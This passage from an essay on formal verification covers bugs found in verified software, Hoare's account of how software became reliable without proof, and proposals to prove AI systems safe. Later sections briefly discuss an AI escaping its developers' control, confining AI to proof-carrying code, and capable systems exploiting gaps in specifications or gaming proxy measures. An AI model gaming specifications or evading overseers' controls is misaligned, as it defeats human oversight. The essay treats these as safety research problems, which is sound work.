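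One of the 11 interface bugs was really a crash in verified code. When a Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server had to build a list of everything the lagging server had missed. The function that built the list called itself once for each item until it ran out of stack memory and crashed the leading server. Developers had generated the function from verified Rocq code, but the proof didn't cover memory limits.

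The protocols, the rules servers follow to reach agreement, are notoriously hard to implement. Fonseca and colleagues looked for protocol bugs for more than eight months and found none. Their explanation is that such a bug survives only if a matching flaw in the specification or the verifier hides the programmer's mistake.

They also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems in real use. Of the 555 bugs, 12 (about 2%) were in protocols, 230 in data storage and 160 in management tools. They warn against comparing totals, since these systems are much larger than the three verified prototypes and have many more features and users. The proofs had dealt with protocols, the part that is hardest to reason about, but most of the reported bugs were in kinds of code that the prototypes either left unverified or didn't have.

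The researchers then built tests aimed only at the specifications, interfaces and tools. These detected 13 of the 16 bugs, even though they didn't check the verified code itself. Testers can therefore also use a proof's list of assumptions to decide where to look for bugs.

### Bugs found since 2017

Monniaux and Boulmé reviewed the bugs found in CompCert and its variants up to 2022 and found none in the verified parts. Two were in the unverified front end. Most were in the last step, where unverified code expands the compiler's internal instructions and prints them as text. One variant printed "and" where it should have printed "nand", which gives the opposite result. The mistake went unnoticed because programs rarely need that instruction, until a tester found it by compiling random programs.

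Monniaux and Boulmé also found several errors in CompCert's descriptions of which registers certain instructions overwrite. These apparently caused no wrong output, because CompCert didn't keep anything important in those registers. But a developer could have added a common optimisation, proved it correct and shipped a compiler that generated wrong code. Proving more theorems from those descriptions wouldn't have exposed the errors. Monniaux and Boulmé recommended checking the descriptions against real processors, and thought academics gave too much attention to parts of the system where nobody had found a bug.

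Other studies have found the same weak points. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) reports non-trivial bugs in the specifications of C code that Amazon Web Services had verified. Some of the bugs had lasted for years, and one report prompted Amazon to audit the code on a large scale. *FVSpec* (2026) cites a case in which random testing of a verified library, lean-zip, exposed a memory error. The error was in the software that runs Lean programs, so no theorem about the library could have caught it.

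The proof checkers themselves have a worse recent record. Fonseca and colleagues noted that the critical tool bugs were all outside the core that checks the reasoning. Monniaux and Boulmé cited about one critical bug a year in Rocq, but thought it very unlikely that compiler writers would exploit one by accident without noticing. AI has made it much easier to search for such bugs deliberately. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how Trail of Bits researchers used GPT-5.6 to find a fault in Lean's string handling that let a nonsensical proof appear valid. The fault was outside Lean's kernel, the core that checks proofs.

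Two other bugs that summer were inside Lean's kernel. A researcher found one with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean fixed it on 22 July (Lean, 2026). To exploit it, an attacker needed to run a malicious program alongside the kernel, and such a program already had cruder ways to cheat. The other bug let the kernel accept the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel failed to check certain unused parameters. The independent checker Nanoda did check them, but it accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug, which had already been fixed in Nanoda's current version.

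In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) says he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura still thinks a second checker is worth having, because this false proof needed a separate bug in each program. A third checker, lean4lean, is meant to come with a proof of its own correctness, but it had the same bug as Lean's kernel, in a part that the proof didn't yet cover.

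## How most software became reliable without proof

Almost all software is unverified, like the parts of CompCert where testers kept finding bugs. Yet most of it works well enough that people fly in aircraft that depend on it. Hoare tried to explain this in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996), 27 years after his paper on proving programs correct.

Hoare began with the disasters that people had predicted. Professional programmers delivered code with roughly one to ten errors per thousand lines, and any error could in principle upset a whole system. At that rate, ten million lines would contain 10,000 to 100,000 errors. Telephone exchanges ran on even more code, and their engineers changed it thousands of times a year, yet telephone service had become more reliable. He also cited an analysis by MacKenzie, who wrote about the VIPER case, of several thousand deaths reliably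 attributed to dependence on computers. Software errors explained only about ten of them, and most of those came from wrongly calculated radiation doses for cancer patients.

Hoare attributed the reliability of most software to ordinary engineering habits: design review, testing, debugging and deliberate over-engineering. He relied heavily on what programmers and managers at firms such as IBM and Digital had told him, so his explanation is an expert's judgement that nobody had tested by measurement.

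### Testing the people who write the code

On well-run projects, a design had to pass a review before the team could start the next stage. The designer defended it to colleagues and, if they weren't satisfied, reworked it and came back. When that happened, managers knew at once that delivery would be late. Hoare thought effort was most valuable at the start, when finding a single mistake in the specification could justify all the work.

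These meetings resemble the social process in mathematics that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described in 1979, but Hoare wanted more mathematics in them. He wrote that reviewers find bugs more easily in an argument than in code because each line of an argument depends on at most two earlier lines, while a line of code can depend on every other line in the system.

Testing's contribution was harder to explain, since tests cover only a tiny fraction of a program's possible inputs. Hoare compared it to testing in factories, where engineers test products mainly to learn whether the production line works. If a part fails, they look for the cause in the machines and procedures that made it. Similarly, when a program passes severe tests at the first attempt, that is good evidence that its programmers work carefully, which matters because they also wrote the code that the tests didn't reach.

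This inference fails if programmers write the program to suit the tests. Hoare therefore suggested designing many more tests than anyone would have time to run, then choosing some at random at the last minute.

In 2009 Hoare admitted that he had once been "spectacularly wrong" about testing. He had expected it to become less effective as programs grew, because he hadn't realised that tests "test the programmer, not the program". Programmers who kept failing left the profession. At Microsoft, where he worked after retiring from Oxford, he found programmers filling their code with assertions, which were much like his own preconditions and postconditions. They used the assertions to catch errors during overnight tests and didn't try to prove them.

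### Half a million bugs that hardly ever bite

Correcting bugs one at a time seems to work, even without addressing their source, since users report far fewer new bugs after the first corrections. Hoare guessed that some bugs cause trouble immediately, while a much larger number almost never do. People use even general-purpose programs in repetitive ways, so they soon run into the bugs on the commonly used paths.

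His figures for a mature system allow a rough estimate of how many gentle bugs remain:

1. A typical newly reported bug needs such unlikely circumstances that nobody would expect to see it again for 5,000 years.
2. Users report about 100 of these bugs a year.
3. If each bug appears about once in 5,000 years, the system must contain about 100 × 5,000 = 500,000 of them.
4. Programmers who correct 100 a year will need 1,000 years to remove 100,000, a fifth of the total.

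Hoare concluded that after a certain stage, supplier and customer are both better off leaving such bugs alone. That is probably right for a word processor. But his division of bugs into two kinds was only a conjecture, and he asked other researchers to check it against real error records. This sort of reliability also lasts only while people keep using the program in the same way.

Over-engineering limits the damage from the bugs that remain. A civil engineer calculates the worst load on a beam and makes the beam at least twice as strong. Programmers used cheap memory and processing power to add a similar safety margin. They avoided clever ways of saving space, and they checked for errors that another part of the program should already have caught. Less than 20% of a large system's code ever ran in normal testing and operation, which suggested to Hoare that programmers were over-engineering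 by a factor of about five.

Telephone exchanges also ran "software audits", programs that searched the system's tables for implausible entries and reset them to safe values. On one kind of system, audits increased the average time between crashes from hours to months. This is the opposite of the Titanic effect, in which designers who trust a proof leave out safeguards. But Hoare warned that all this extra code could itself cause failures, and said nobody knew how much of it there was.

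### Concepts instead of certificates

Formal proof had played only a small direct part in this success. But Hoare argued that research on proof had given programmers many of the ideas they used.

Hoare's best example is the "goto" statement, which makes a program jump to another place in its code. Programmers used to be proud of their intricate jumps. Then the Böhm–Jacopini theorem showed that programs can be written without jumps. Senior managers at IBM needed this theorem before they would adopt jump-free programming as company policy, and project managers used it to tell sceptical programmers that they could always avoid jumps. Programs without jumps are also easier to prove correct, which Hoare took as a scientific explanation of why people find them easier to understand.

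He made a similar case for data types, which let a compiler check that a variable never takes a value of the wrong kind, and for hiding a module's internal variables from the rest of the program. He thought industry was about 20 years behind research and considered that gap healthy, because a firm that relies on unfinished research fails if that research fails.

Hoare had spent his career on this research, so he had a motive to find it useful. Programmers might have dropped "goto" anyway after enough bad experiences. Data types are stronger evidence for his view because a type checker proves a modest property of the whole program every time someone compiles it.

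### The US government's top security rating

Hoare was describing an industry that had mostly never tried proof, although the US Department of Defense had tried to create a market for it. In August 1983 the department published criteria for rating the security of commercial computer systems, known as the Orange Book. The ratings ran from D up to A1. For an A1 rating, a firm had to write a formal specification of its system and show, partly by machine-assisted proof, that the specification agreed with a mathematical model of security.

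A1 did not require a proof about the code. According to *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015), early drafts included a higher class, A2, that required verification down to the source code, but the final version mentioned such verification only as a possibility "beyond A1".

The officials in charge expected firms to start with the lower ratings and work their way up, but according to Lipner's figures, this didn't happen. Of 76 evaluations completed between 1984 and 1998, 60 were in the two modest classes, C2 and B1, and only four were in A1. Some were repeat evaluations of new versions, so they covered fewer than 76 products. By the late 1980s officials had set agencies a much lower goal, with the new slogan "C2 by '92".

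In the late 1990s, vulnerability researchers showed that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. In 2014 the scheme's American successor stopped doing broad evaluations of operating systems, on the grounds that they didn't improve security enough to justify their cost. Lipner, who had taken part as a vendor, judged that the Orange Book had done more harm than good, partly because it led researchers and firms to pursue unproductive approaches.

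### Chips, encryption and cloud services

Chip makers took up proof because of an expensive bug in Intel's Pentium processor. The processor used a lookup table for division, and a mathematical error in the table's definition left out 16 entries. Five of the missing entries could make a division slightly inaccurate, according to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024). Only about one value in nine billion triggered the bug. Intel's testers found it in May 1994, but it became notorious after Professor Thomas Nicely drew attention to it.

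This bug rarely caused errors, so by that measure it was one of Hoare's gentle bugs. But a software update couldn't fix the chips Intel had already sold, and in January 1995 the company announced a charge of $475 million. *Chips with Confidence* (2016), a set of Intel slides, cites a 2003 estimate that a similar bug could by then have cost $12 billion.

Intel began proving properties of its floating-point hardware in 1996, according to *Formally Verifying Processor Security* (McLellan, 2019). Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues later made formal verification the main way of checking the part of the Core i7 processor that carries out the chip's basic operations (*Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel® Core™ i7 Processor Execution Engine*). They dropped coverage-driven testing of that part entirely, so proof replaced one kind of testing there, as Hoare had hoped in 1969.

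In *Floating-point verification*, Harrison gave reasons why hardware suits proof better than most software does. The physical layout of a chip rules out "spaghetti hardware", so designers have to work in modules. Computers can also do more of the proofs without expert help. Arithmetic comes with a specification too, since everyone agrees what the right quotient is.

Cloud services have a different reason to care about rare bugs. At one million requests a second, a one-in-a-billion event happens about every 17 minutes. Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2014), in *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services*, reported that engineers at Amazon's cloud business had used formal specifications since 2011. They also noted that people are bad at judging how often "extremely rare" events occur in a system that handles millions of requests a second.

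Amazon's engineers mostly use model checking. They write a simplified model of a design, and a program searches the states the model can reach for one that breaks a rule. Thirty components with just two states each can have more than a billion combinations, so engineers have to leave most of the detail out of the model. *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (2025) describes how model checking exposed several design errors when engineers changed Amazon's storage service, S3, so that a reader always sees the latest version of a file. A newer tool, PObserve, compares logs from running systems with the model to help catch differences.

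Amazon saves full proof for small, critical parts of its software, such as the code that decides who may access what and the boundary that separates a customer's virtual machine from the computer that hosts it. Its engineers also proved that a faster version of RSA, a widely used encryption method, was correct. The new version could handle up to 94% more work on one of Amazon's processors, but its code was intricate, and cautious engineers might have rejected it without the proof. Amazon still tests a great deal. Before its Prime Day sale in 2024, its retail business ran 733 experiments in which it deliberately introduced faults.

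### Tools that check one thing

Most programmers who benefit from verification never write a proof. They use a static analyser, a tool that examines code without running it. An analyser can track the range of values each variable might have. For example, if a program contains y := x + 1 and x always lies between 0 and 100, the analyser works out that y lies between 1 and 101, so the addition can't overflow. If it can't find an upper limit for x, it prints a warning, which may be a false alarm. Programmers don't have to specify what y is for, because they almost never want an accidental overflow.

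*Program Correctness through Self-Certification* says that such tools routinely examine programs with millions of lines, but that they typically look for particular faults and don't establish that a program does its job. The article recommends another inexpensive method, in which a program supplies evidence for each answer and a small verified checker inspects that evidence.

For example, a sorting program turns the list 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. Checking that the output is in order is easy, but checking that it contains the same numbers as the input is about as hard as sorting them. If the program also reports where each number came from, here positions 2, 3 and 1, a checker can confirm that each number matches the one at its reported position and that no position appears twice. The same checker works for every sorting program that reports positions. If a bug produces a wrong answer, the checker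 will reject it. CompCert handles register allocation in much the same way.

AI has added another use for formal descriptions that stops short of full proof. In September 2026 Tolmach and Klaus described an experiment by Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code. He asked a model to write a formal description of one of the company's software kits, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed bug fixes, some for faults that depend on timing. Tolmach and Klaus called this an excellent way to find bugs but pointed out that it didn't settle whether the code was correct.

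Keles wrote in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that AI had made formal verification mainstream over the previous year. But the words "formally verified" give him little confidence in a system, because people use them for very different things.

### Cost, changing requirements and missing specifications

Proof stalled elsewhere partly because it was expensive. The usual example is seL4, which took 20 person-years, but even small programs needed a lot of work. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* cites a 1,000-line compiler optimisation that needed 10,000 lines of proof and more than a year of an expert's time. Intel could spread such costs over huge numbers of chips. But Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the original version of SCOMP, the first system to receive an A1 rating, and never broke even. AI-written proofs are now quickly lowering the cost of verification.

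Changing requirements were a separate problem. Digital started work on a system for the A1 rating in 1981 and began full field tests in late 1989. By then many customers had moved from large shared computers to workstations, and the product didn't support Ethernet, the standard office network. Lipner, the manager responsible, recalled that Digital cancelled it in 1990 because the market was too small. Faster proof would have shortened the delay, part of which came from the verification and evaluation that A1 required, but it wouldn't have helped Digital predict in 1981 what customers would want in 1990.

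The lack of good specifications has been the most persistent obstacle, and it affected even the Orange Book, which had a formal model of security. The model was supposed to stop secret information from reaching people without clearance. When the US Naval Research Laboratory tried a system based on it for military email, the system was almost unusable. Designers could exempt trusted programs from the rules, but the exemptions weakened what the proofs had established. John McLean, who worked at the laboratory, claimed in 1985 that the model's main theorem also held for a system that answered every request by reducing all its files to the lowest level of secrecy. Specialists disagreed about whether this refuted the model, but it shows how easily a system can satisfy a security theorem without being secure.

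Chip makers had the best specifications, but even these had gaps. Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions they will need and running them early. In the late 2010s researchers discovered Spectre and related attacks, which use these predictions to work out what a program has read from memory. McLellan notes that the weakness had been in every modern processor for 20 years. Intel had been proving properties of its chips for most of that time, but a proof that a chip divides correctly doesn't cover what an attacker can learn from its wrong predictions.

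Amazon's engineers have a similar difficulty with overloads. A brief surge in traffic can leave a cloud system stuck even after the traffic falls, for instance because programs that got no reply keep resending their requests. *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* calls this one of the most important causes of cloud outages and says it doesn't fit neatly into the kinds of property that formal models usually cover.

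### Failures that people can see and survive

Hoare's explanation depends on people noticing failures and correcting what caused them. His figure of ten deaths covers only failures that someone traced to software, and there is good reason to doubt that hospitals trace them all. A lecture on computer-related harm to patients (Gresham College, 2018) cites official British figures of 10,800 incidents a year, from all causes, that result in serious harm or death. The lecturers thought the true number was higher and listed reasons why such events go unreported. Software may therefore have caused well over ten deaths, but nobody knows how many.

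The argument about gentle bugs also assumes that users run into bugs by chance, but an attacker looks for the unlikely circumstances that trigger a bug and creates them. Hoare had long heard people predict that a fatal accident and an expensive lawsuit would persuade industry to adopt verification. It never happened. After a software error destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, managers responded with more testing. Hackers finally got the industry interested, because they exploited faults that no reasonable set of tests would find, even "bringing dead code cunningly to life". Over-engineering also looks less safe as a result, since attackers can use the 80% of code that normally never runs.

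In October 2026 Anthropic wrote that AI can now easily find and exploit software bugs, and that the standard defences against cyberattacks are no longer enough. If so, many of the half-million bugs that used to cost less to leave alone than to fix are now worth fixing.

Some failures also do too much harm for developers to rely on learning from them. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries. The earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. According to Leveson's *Safeware*, the Therac-25 relied more on software for this protection. Its designers had given up some of the over-engineering that Hoare recommended.

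Hoare saw the same limit in the audits that kept telephone exchanges running. An audit could discard a suspicious record, and nobody minded much if that lost a call. Hoare wrote that using the same method in air traffic control would certainly cause aircraft to crash.

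## Proposals to build AI systems with proofs of safety

Ordinary software became reliable largely because people could survive its failures and correct them. Some researchers think this won't work for powerful AI systems, because a single failure might do irreversible harm, and they want such systems proved safe before anyone runs them.

Two proposals have shaped work on proving AI systems safe. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes using interpretability to turn what a neural network has learned into ordinary code, and then proving the code safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking the AI's behaviour against a mathematical model of the world, which doesn't require anyone to understand the AI.

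### Replacing the network with proved code

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that neural networks are powerful because of how they learn, not how they run. A training procedure can calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the network's errors, and then adjust all the parameters a little. Nobody can nudge a Python program in this way, so a search for a good program has to try out separate candidates. But once training has found a good algorithm, a network is only one of many ways to run it. They would therefore use networks to discover algorithms and run something else:

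1. Developers train a network until it does its task well.
2. People, with help from AI, write the specification that the finished system must meet.
3. Another AI reads the network's parameters, using interpretability tools, and rewrites what the network has learned as ordinary code.
4. An AI proves that the code meets the specification, and a simple checker that no AI wrote confirms the proof.
5. Manufacturers build hardware that refuses to run any program without such a proof.

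The last step extends proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Each program comes with a proof, which the computer checks before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro want similar checks in drones and DNA synthesisers. They don't expect anyone to verify large networks directly, because the insides of language models look "far too messy".

For step 3, a language model could also write the code from scratch. They worried that an AI able to express everything it knows as code might have to be as capable as the systems they wanted to make safe, and that by then it could be too late.

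Their forecast for step 4 has held up well. In 2023 they hoped that AI would soon prove properties of programs far faster than people, and it now does. Steps 2 and 3 have progressed much more slowly.

They also argue that proof is the only safe path. A computer has a finite number of states, so a safety property either holds in all of them, in which case a proof exists, or fails in at least one, which an attacker might find. This logic is correct but has little practical force, because the proof may amount to checking every state. A memory of only 300 bits has 2³⁰⁰ states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so a system can be safe even though nobody will ever find the proof. The argument is also about a formal description of the computer, and a real computer can differ from its description, as Fetzer and Barwise pointed out in the 1980s.

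### Checking actions against a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues include Tegmark and Omohundro, as well as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. David Dalrymple himself was then at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government body that funds research. They use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for any system with three components:

- The world model describes what could happen after each action the AI might take.
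- The safety specification says which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier calculates, or puts a limit on, how far the AI could fall short of the specification if the world model is right.

In their notation, the AI's policy π chooses an action based on everything it has observed and done so far. The world model m takes the current state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of policy and model, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range, such as above 0.999999.

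The world model returns a set of distributions because some things, especially people, are too hard to predict. A model for a self-driving car might include the possibilities that a pedestrian stops, keeps walking or runs into the road, without assigning them probabilities. The verifier then has to show that the car is safe in all three cases.

This definition does not refer to how the policy works inside. The verifier can check each action the AI proposes and block the ones that fail, much as CompCert's small checker rejects bad answers from an unverified algorithm.

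The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how much. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model stays safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only about 37% if ε is one in a thousand. They therefore suggest monitoring whether events still fit the model and switching to a trustworthy backup system if they don't.

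People also have to understand the world model to judge whether to trust it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this to be easier than understanding the AI, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays it well. But no one can write down the rules of an economy, and for such settings they suggest having AI build the world model. People may then need interpretability to understand that model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still presents formally analysable learned world models as a vision for the next generation of AI agents.

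### Which claims depend on the AI's internals

The two papers overlap, and each contains claims of both kinds.

| Claim | Does anyone have to understand the network? |
|---|---|
| A program extracted from a network is safe to run in its place | Yes, to extract the program, but the proof is only about the program |
| A network is safe because a program extracted from it is safe | Yes, and the two must match on every input that the claim covers |
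| A program that an AI wrote from scratch meets its specification | No |
| An action that an AI proposes is safe according to the world model | No, but someone has to understand the world model |
| A DNA synthesiser refuses certain sequences, whoever orders them | No |
| An AI never gives advice that it believes to be harmful | Yes, because someone has to read its beliefs |

The top two rows differ in whether the extracted program replaces the network. If it does, a mismatch between the two may make the program worse at its job but can't invalidate the proof. The same was true when seL4's programmers rewrote their prototype in C. If the network stays in use, the guarantee doesn't cover it wherever its behavior differs from the program's.

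### Programs extracted from networks so far

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated extraction for very small networks. They used recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a few numbers forward as memory. When a network had learned to add binary numbers, its memory values fell into four tight clusters. Four clusters can represent two bits, which turned out to be the current digit of the answer and the carry. The software then looked for short formulas linking these bits to the next pair of digits, and found two rules:

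- The answer's digit is 1 if an odd number of the two digits and the carry are 1.
- The new carry is 1 if at least two of them are 1.

This is ordinary column addition. The method produced a fully accurate Python program for 32 of 62 simple tasks. It failed when a network stored continuous quantities or when noise put a few wrong entries into an otherwise regular table.

The team then translated the adder by hand into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, and proved it correct for all pairs of ten-digit binary numbers. This completed the whole sequence of learning, extraction and proof for a toy example. But there are only 1,048,576 such pairs, so a computer could have tested them all in moments. The specification also keeps only the last ten digits of the sum, so the proof allows the same overflow as in the y := x + 1 example, and a program that adds 1 to 1,023 and gets 0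 counts as correct.

Later researchers moved on to transformers, the kind of network behind language models. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) designed a transformer that training pushes towards all-or-nothing choices, which makes it easier to read. Their method did about as well as the 2024 method on the tasks both could handle, and it also recovered formulas for continuous quantities, such as the motion of a damped spring. But the adder it extracted was right only 99% of the time, and its program for a particle in a magnetic field was right 2% of the time. The design also deliberately gives up some of an ordinary transformer's abilities.

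Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translated small, ordinary transformers into programs. The translation is exact if one step of the network's arithmetic can be simplified without changing its answers. For one network that finds the most frequent character in a string, the program had 16,201,616 lines, which they reduced to three by removing everything that made little difference.

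Huang and colleagues counted a short program as a success if it gave the same answers as the network on at least 90% of sampled inputs. They met that standard on all eight algorithmic tasks for which a network could handle longer inputs than it had trained on, and on none of the other three. A program that matches the network exactly is far too long to read, and a proof about the short program doesn't cover the inputs on which its answers differ from the network's. They think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, though parts of one might.

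*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) offers some support for that last idea. It describes short programs that imitate attention heads, the components of a language model that select which earlier words to use. Replacing some heads with these programs didn't substantially change the model's behaviour.

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports a closer match, for a network that was not trained. AI models directly wrote the parameters of networks that play the video game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to destroy bricks. OpenAI's Astra used 4% of the available parameters, while ordinary training set nearly all of them. AI agents then translated Astra's network into Python that matched it in every game state, and found that the network ignored the bricks. Like program verification, extraction works best on systems whose designers kept them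 simple.

### Defining "must not help cause serious harm"

Even a perfect verifier needs a specification. Most people would accept "an AI must not help anyone cause serious harm" as a rough guide, but nearly every word of that rule would need a formal definition before a verifier could check it.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a starting point for defining harm. They give each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and choose a default utility to represent what is normal in the situation. An action causes harm if its outcome has a lower utility than the default and a different action would have led to a better outcome.

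Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is safe to mix two cleaning products that give off a poisonous gas when combined. The chatbot says yes, and the user falls ill, an outcome with a utility of 0.3. A warning would have led to a utility of 0.9, which is also the default. Both conditions hold, so the answer caused harm.

Now suppose the chatbot refuses to answer, and the user, who had planned to mix the products anyway, falls ill, an outcome valued at 0.3. If the default is still 0.9, the refusal caused harm. But if the default is what would have happened without the chatbot, it is also 0.3, and the refusal caused no harm because the outcome isn't below the default. Whoever sets the default therefore decides whether an AI has a duty to warn people.

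"Help cause" is no easier to define. On a simple test, an answer causes an attack only if the attack wouldn't have happened without it. If an attacker could have got the same instructions from either of two chatbots, neither chatbot's answer counts as a cause. Dalrymple and colleagues say their account of causation is simplified. More elaborate definitions exist, but someone would still have to choose one.

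The rule also needs a limit on probability, since almost any chemistry lesson has a tiny chance of helping a poisoner. A limit of one in a million per answer would still permit about 1,000 harmful answers in every billion. And "serious" needs a threshold that settles whether a small harm to a million people counts.

A full formal version might require that, for every conversation and everything the world model allows people to do afterwards, the probability that the AI's answer causes an outcome with utility below u within T years is at most p. People would have to supply u, T and p, the utilities, the defaults, a definition of cause and a model of how readers use what they learn. They would also need a separate specification for usefulness, because an AI that refused every request might satisfy this one, just as the program y := 7 satisfied the specification y > 0.

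Dalrymple and colleagues discuss several ways to make this easier, and each has a cost:

- **Measure something simpler.** A specification could use hospital admissions as a measure of harm, but an AI could then meet it by discouraging sick people from going to hospital. A stand-in that works in normal conditions often fails once a capable system optimises for it.
- **Learn the specification from data.** People's choices are usually compatible with many different sets of preferences, even with unlimited data. If the learned definition of harm is itself a neural network, the proof shows only that this network would label the outcome harmless.
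- **Refer to the AI's beliefs.** Forbidding advice that the AI believes to be harmful avoids modelling the whole world, but requires a reliable way to read beliefs from the network.
- **Get help from AI.** An AI can propose definitions, criticise them and find cases where two of them disagree. This is probably the most useful of the four, but people still have to say which answer they want in those cases.

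Tegmark and Omohundro suggest working on easier specifications before trying to formalise "don't drive humanity extinct". One example is that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Starting there is sensible, and such proofs would be valuable. But a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials, so even this specification leaves out part of what people want.

### DNA, bodies and machines

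In 2024, critics with engineering backgrounds objected that these proposals promise proofs about the physical world, although proofs apply only to symbols. They pointed to the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers formally checked parts of its software, but the checks covered errors in the program, not whether the rover would land safely.

The critics thought biology would be even harder. Tegmark and Omohundro had written that AI for designing biochemicals would produce only designs that were "provably safe for humans". Predicting the effects of a new virus with that confidence would require simulating a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

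A simulation also needs accurate starting data. In 2024 researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1,400 terabytes of data. At that rate a map of a whole brain would need 1.4 billion terabytes, and the map would describe only one person.

Another objection is that a buyer with a valid proof about a machine still has to find out whether their machine is the one the proof describes. VIPER's buyers faced this problem with a simple chip, and a person using a chatbot over the internet has even less chance of checking.

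Defenders replied that the useful properties are much narrower and don't require simulating a body. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. If the pathogens are on a list, the machine only has to compare sequences, which is an ordinary software problem. That answers the objection for known pathogens but not for new ones, which are the main worry if AI can design them. The same paper also includes a broader example, a system that rejects any sequence someone could use to make a pathogen or toxin, so the critics didn't make up the ambitious version.

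Both proposals rely on secure hardware to address the gap between a proof and a physical machine. Tegmark and Omohundro want devices with sensors that detect tampering and then erase the cryptographic keys the devices need to work. They list a formal theory of tamper detection among the unsolved problems and concede that an attacker with enough energy can probably destroy any device.

The proponents' most general reply is to use conservative bounds. A world model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen, as long as it includes everything that might happen. This works well for a robot arm that must stay out of a marked area, since engineers can assume the worst about its motors and still leave it room to move. It works badly for a chatbot, because a world model that includes everything readers could physically do with an answer would rule out almost every answer about chemistry.

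Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can plan well enough to threaten humanity, accurate world models must be possible. But a planner needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, while a verifier has to cover every way things could go wrong. Their more convincing argument is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Cohn also asked for such assumptions to be made explicit, in 1989.

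The critics also predicted that AI would not help much until it was superhuman, which would be too late. This prediction now looks too pessimistic about proofs, but AI has done less to weaken their main objection, which was about modelling bodies and societies.

### Where specifications are strong enough

Some people who work on formal methods for AI security accept most of these objections and still want many more proofs. They think specifications are strong enough for pure functions, programs whose only effect is to turn an input into an output, such as sorting a list or y := x + 1. They don't think specifications are strong enough for human values, or even for mechanical engineering, where a capable AI would exploit whatever the specification left out.

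They have also largely given up on proving things about networks themselves, partly because an experiment with compact proofs for tiny transformers implied that large ones would take too much work. They would rather have AI prove that the software everyone depends on is correct, including the programs that control remote access to computers. An AI that escaped its developers' control could then break into fewer systems.

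They also suggest confining an AI so that it can act only by submitting code with a proof that the code meets a specification written by its overseers. The overseers wouldn't need to know anything about the network that produced the code. This could work today for a sorting program. For a program that sends emails, the overseers would first have to specify how the emails may affect the people who read them.

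## Proofs about small networks drawn from an understanding of how they work

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct attempt so far to turn an interpretation into a theorem, though the experiment put some formal-methods researchers off proving things about networks. Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to pick the largest of several numbers, worked out how the networks did it, and used that knowledge to prove how often the networks were right. Their theorems are about the trained networks themselves, not about programs extracted from them.

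### Picking the largest of four numbers

Each input is a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the network should output the largest. For 5, 40, 12, 38, the correct output is 40. The network has a single layer with one attention head, which sets how much weight each position in the input gets. It lacks the other processing layers that language models place between their attention layers. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, and on average they were correct on 99.92% of inputs.

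The theorem for each network gives a lower bound, b, on its accuracy, which is the fraction of all possible inputs it answers correctly. A program calculates b from the network's parameters, and a pen-and-paper argument proves that b never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever parameters the program receives. The length of the proof is the amount of arithmetic the program does, and the time people spend finding the proof doesn't count. As with y := x + 1, the pen-and-paper argument assumes exact numbers but the computer rounds them, so Gross and colleagues had to treat the difference separately.

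A program that always reports b = 0 gives a valid proof that is very short but useless. At the other extreme, a brute-force proof runs the network on every input. If the input is a list of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs, which a computer can check. Each extra number in the list multiplies the inputs by 64, so for lists of 20 there are about 10³⁶, and the brute-force proof would take roughly 2⁷⁰ times as much computing as training the language model GPT-3.

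### How the explanation shortens the proof

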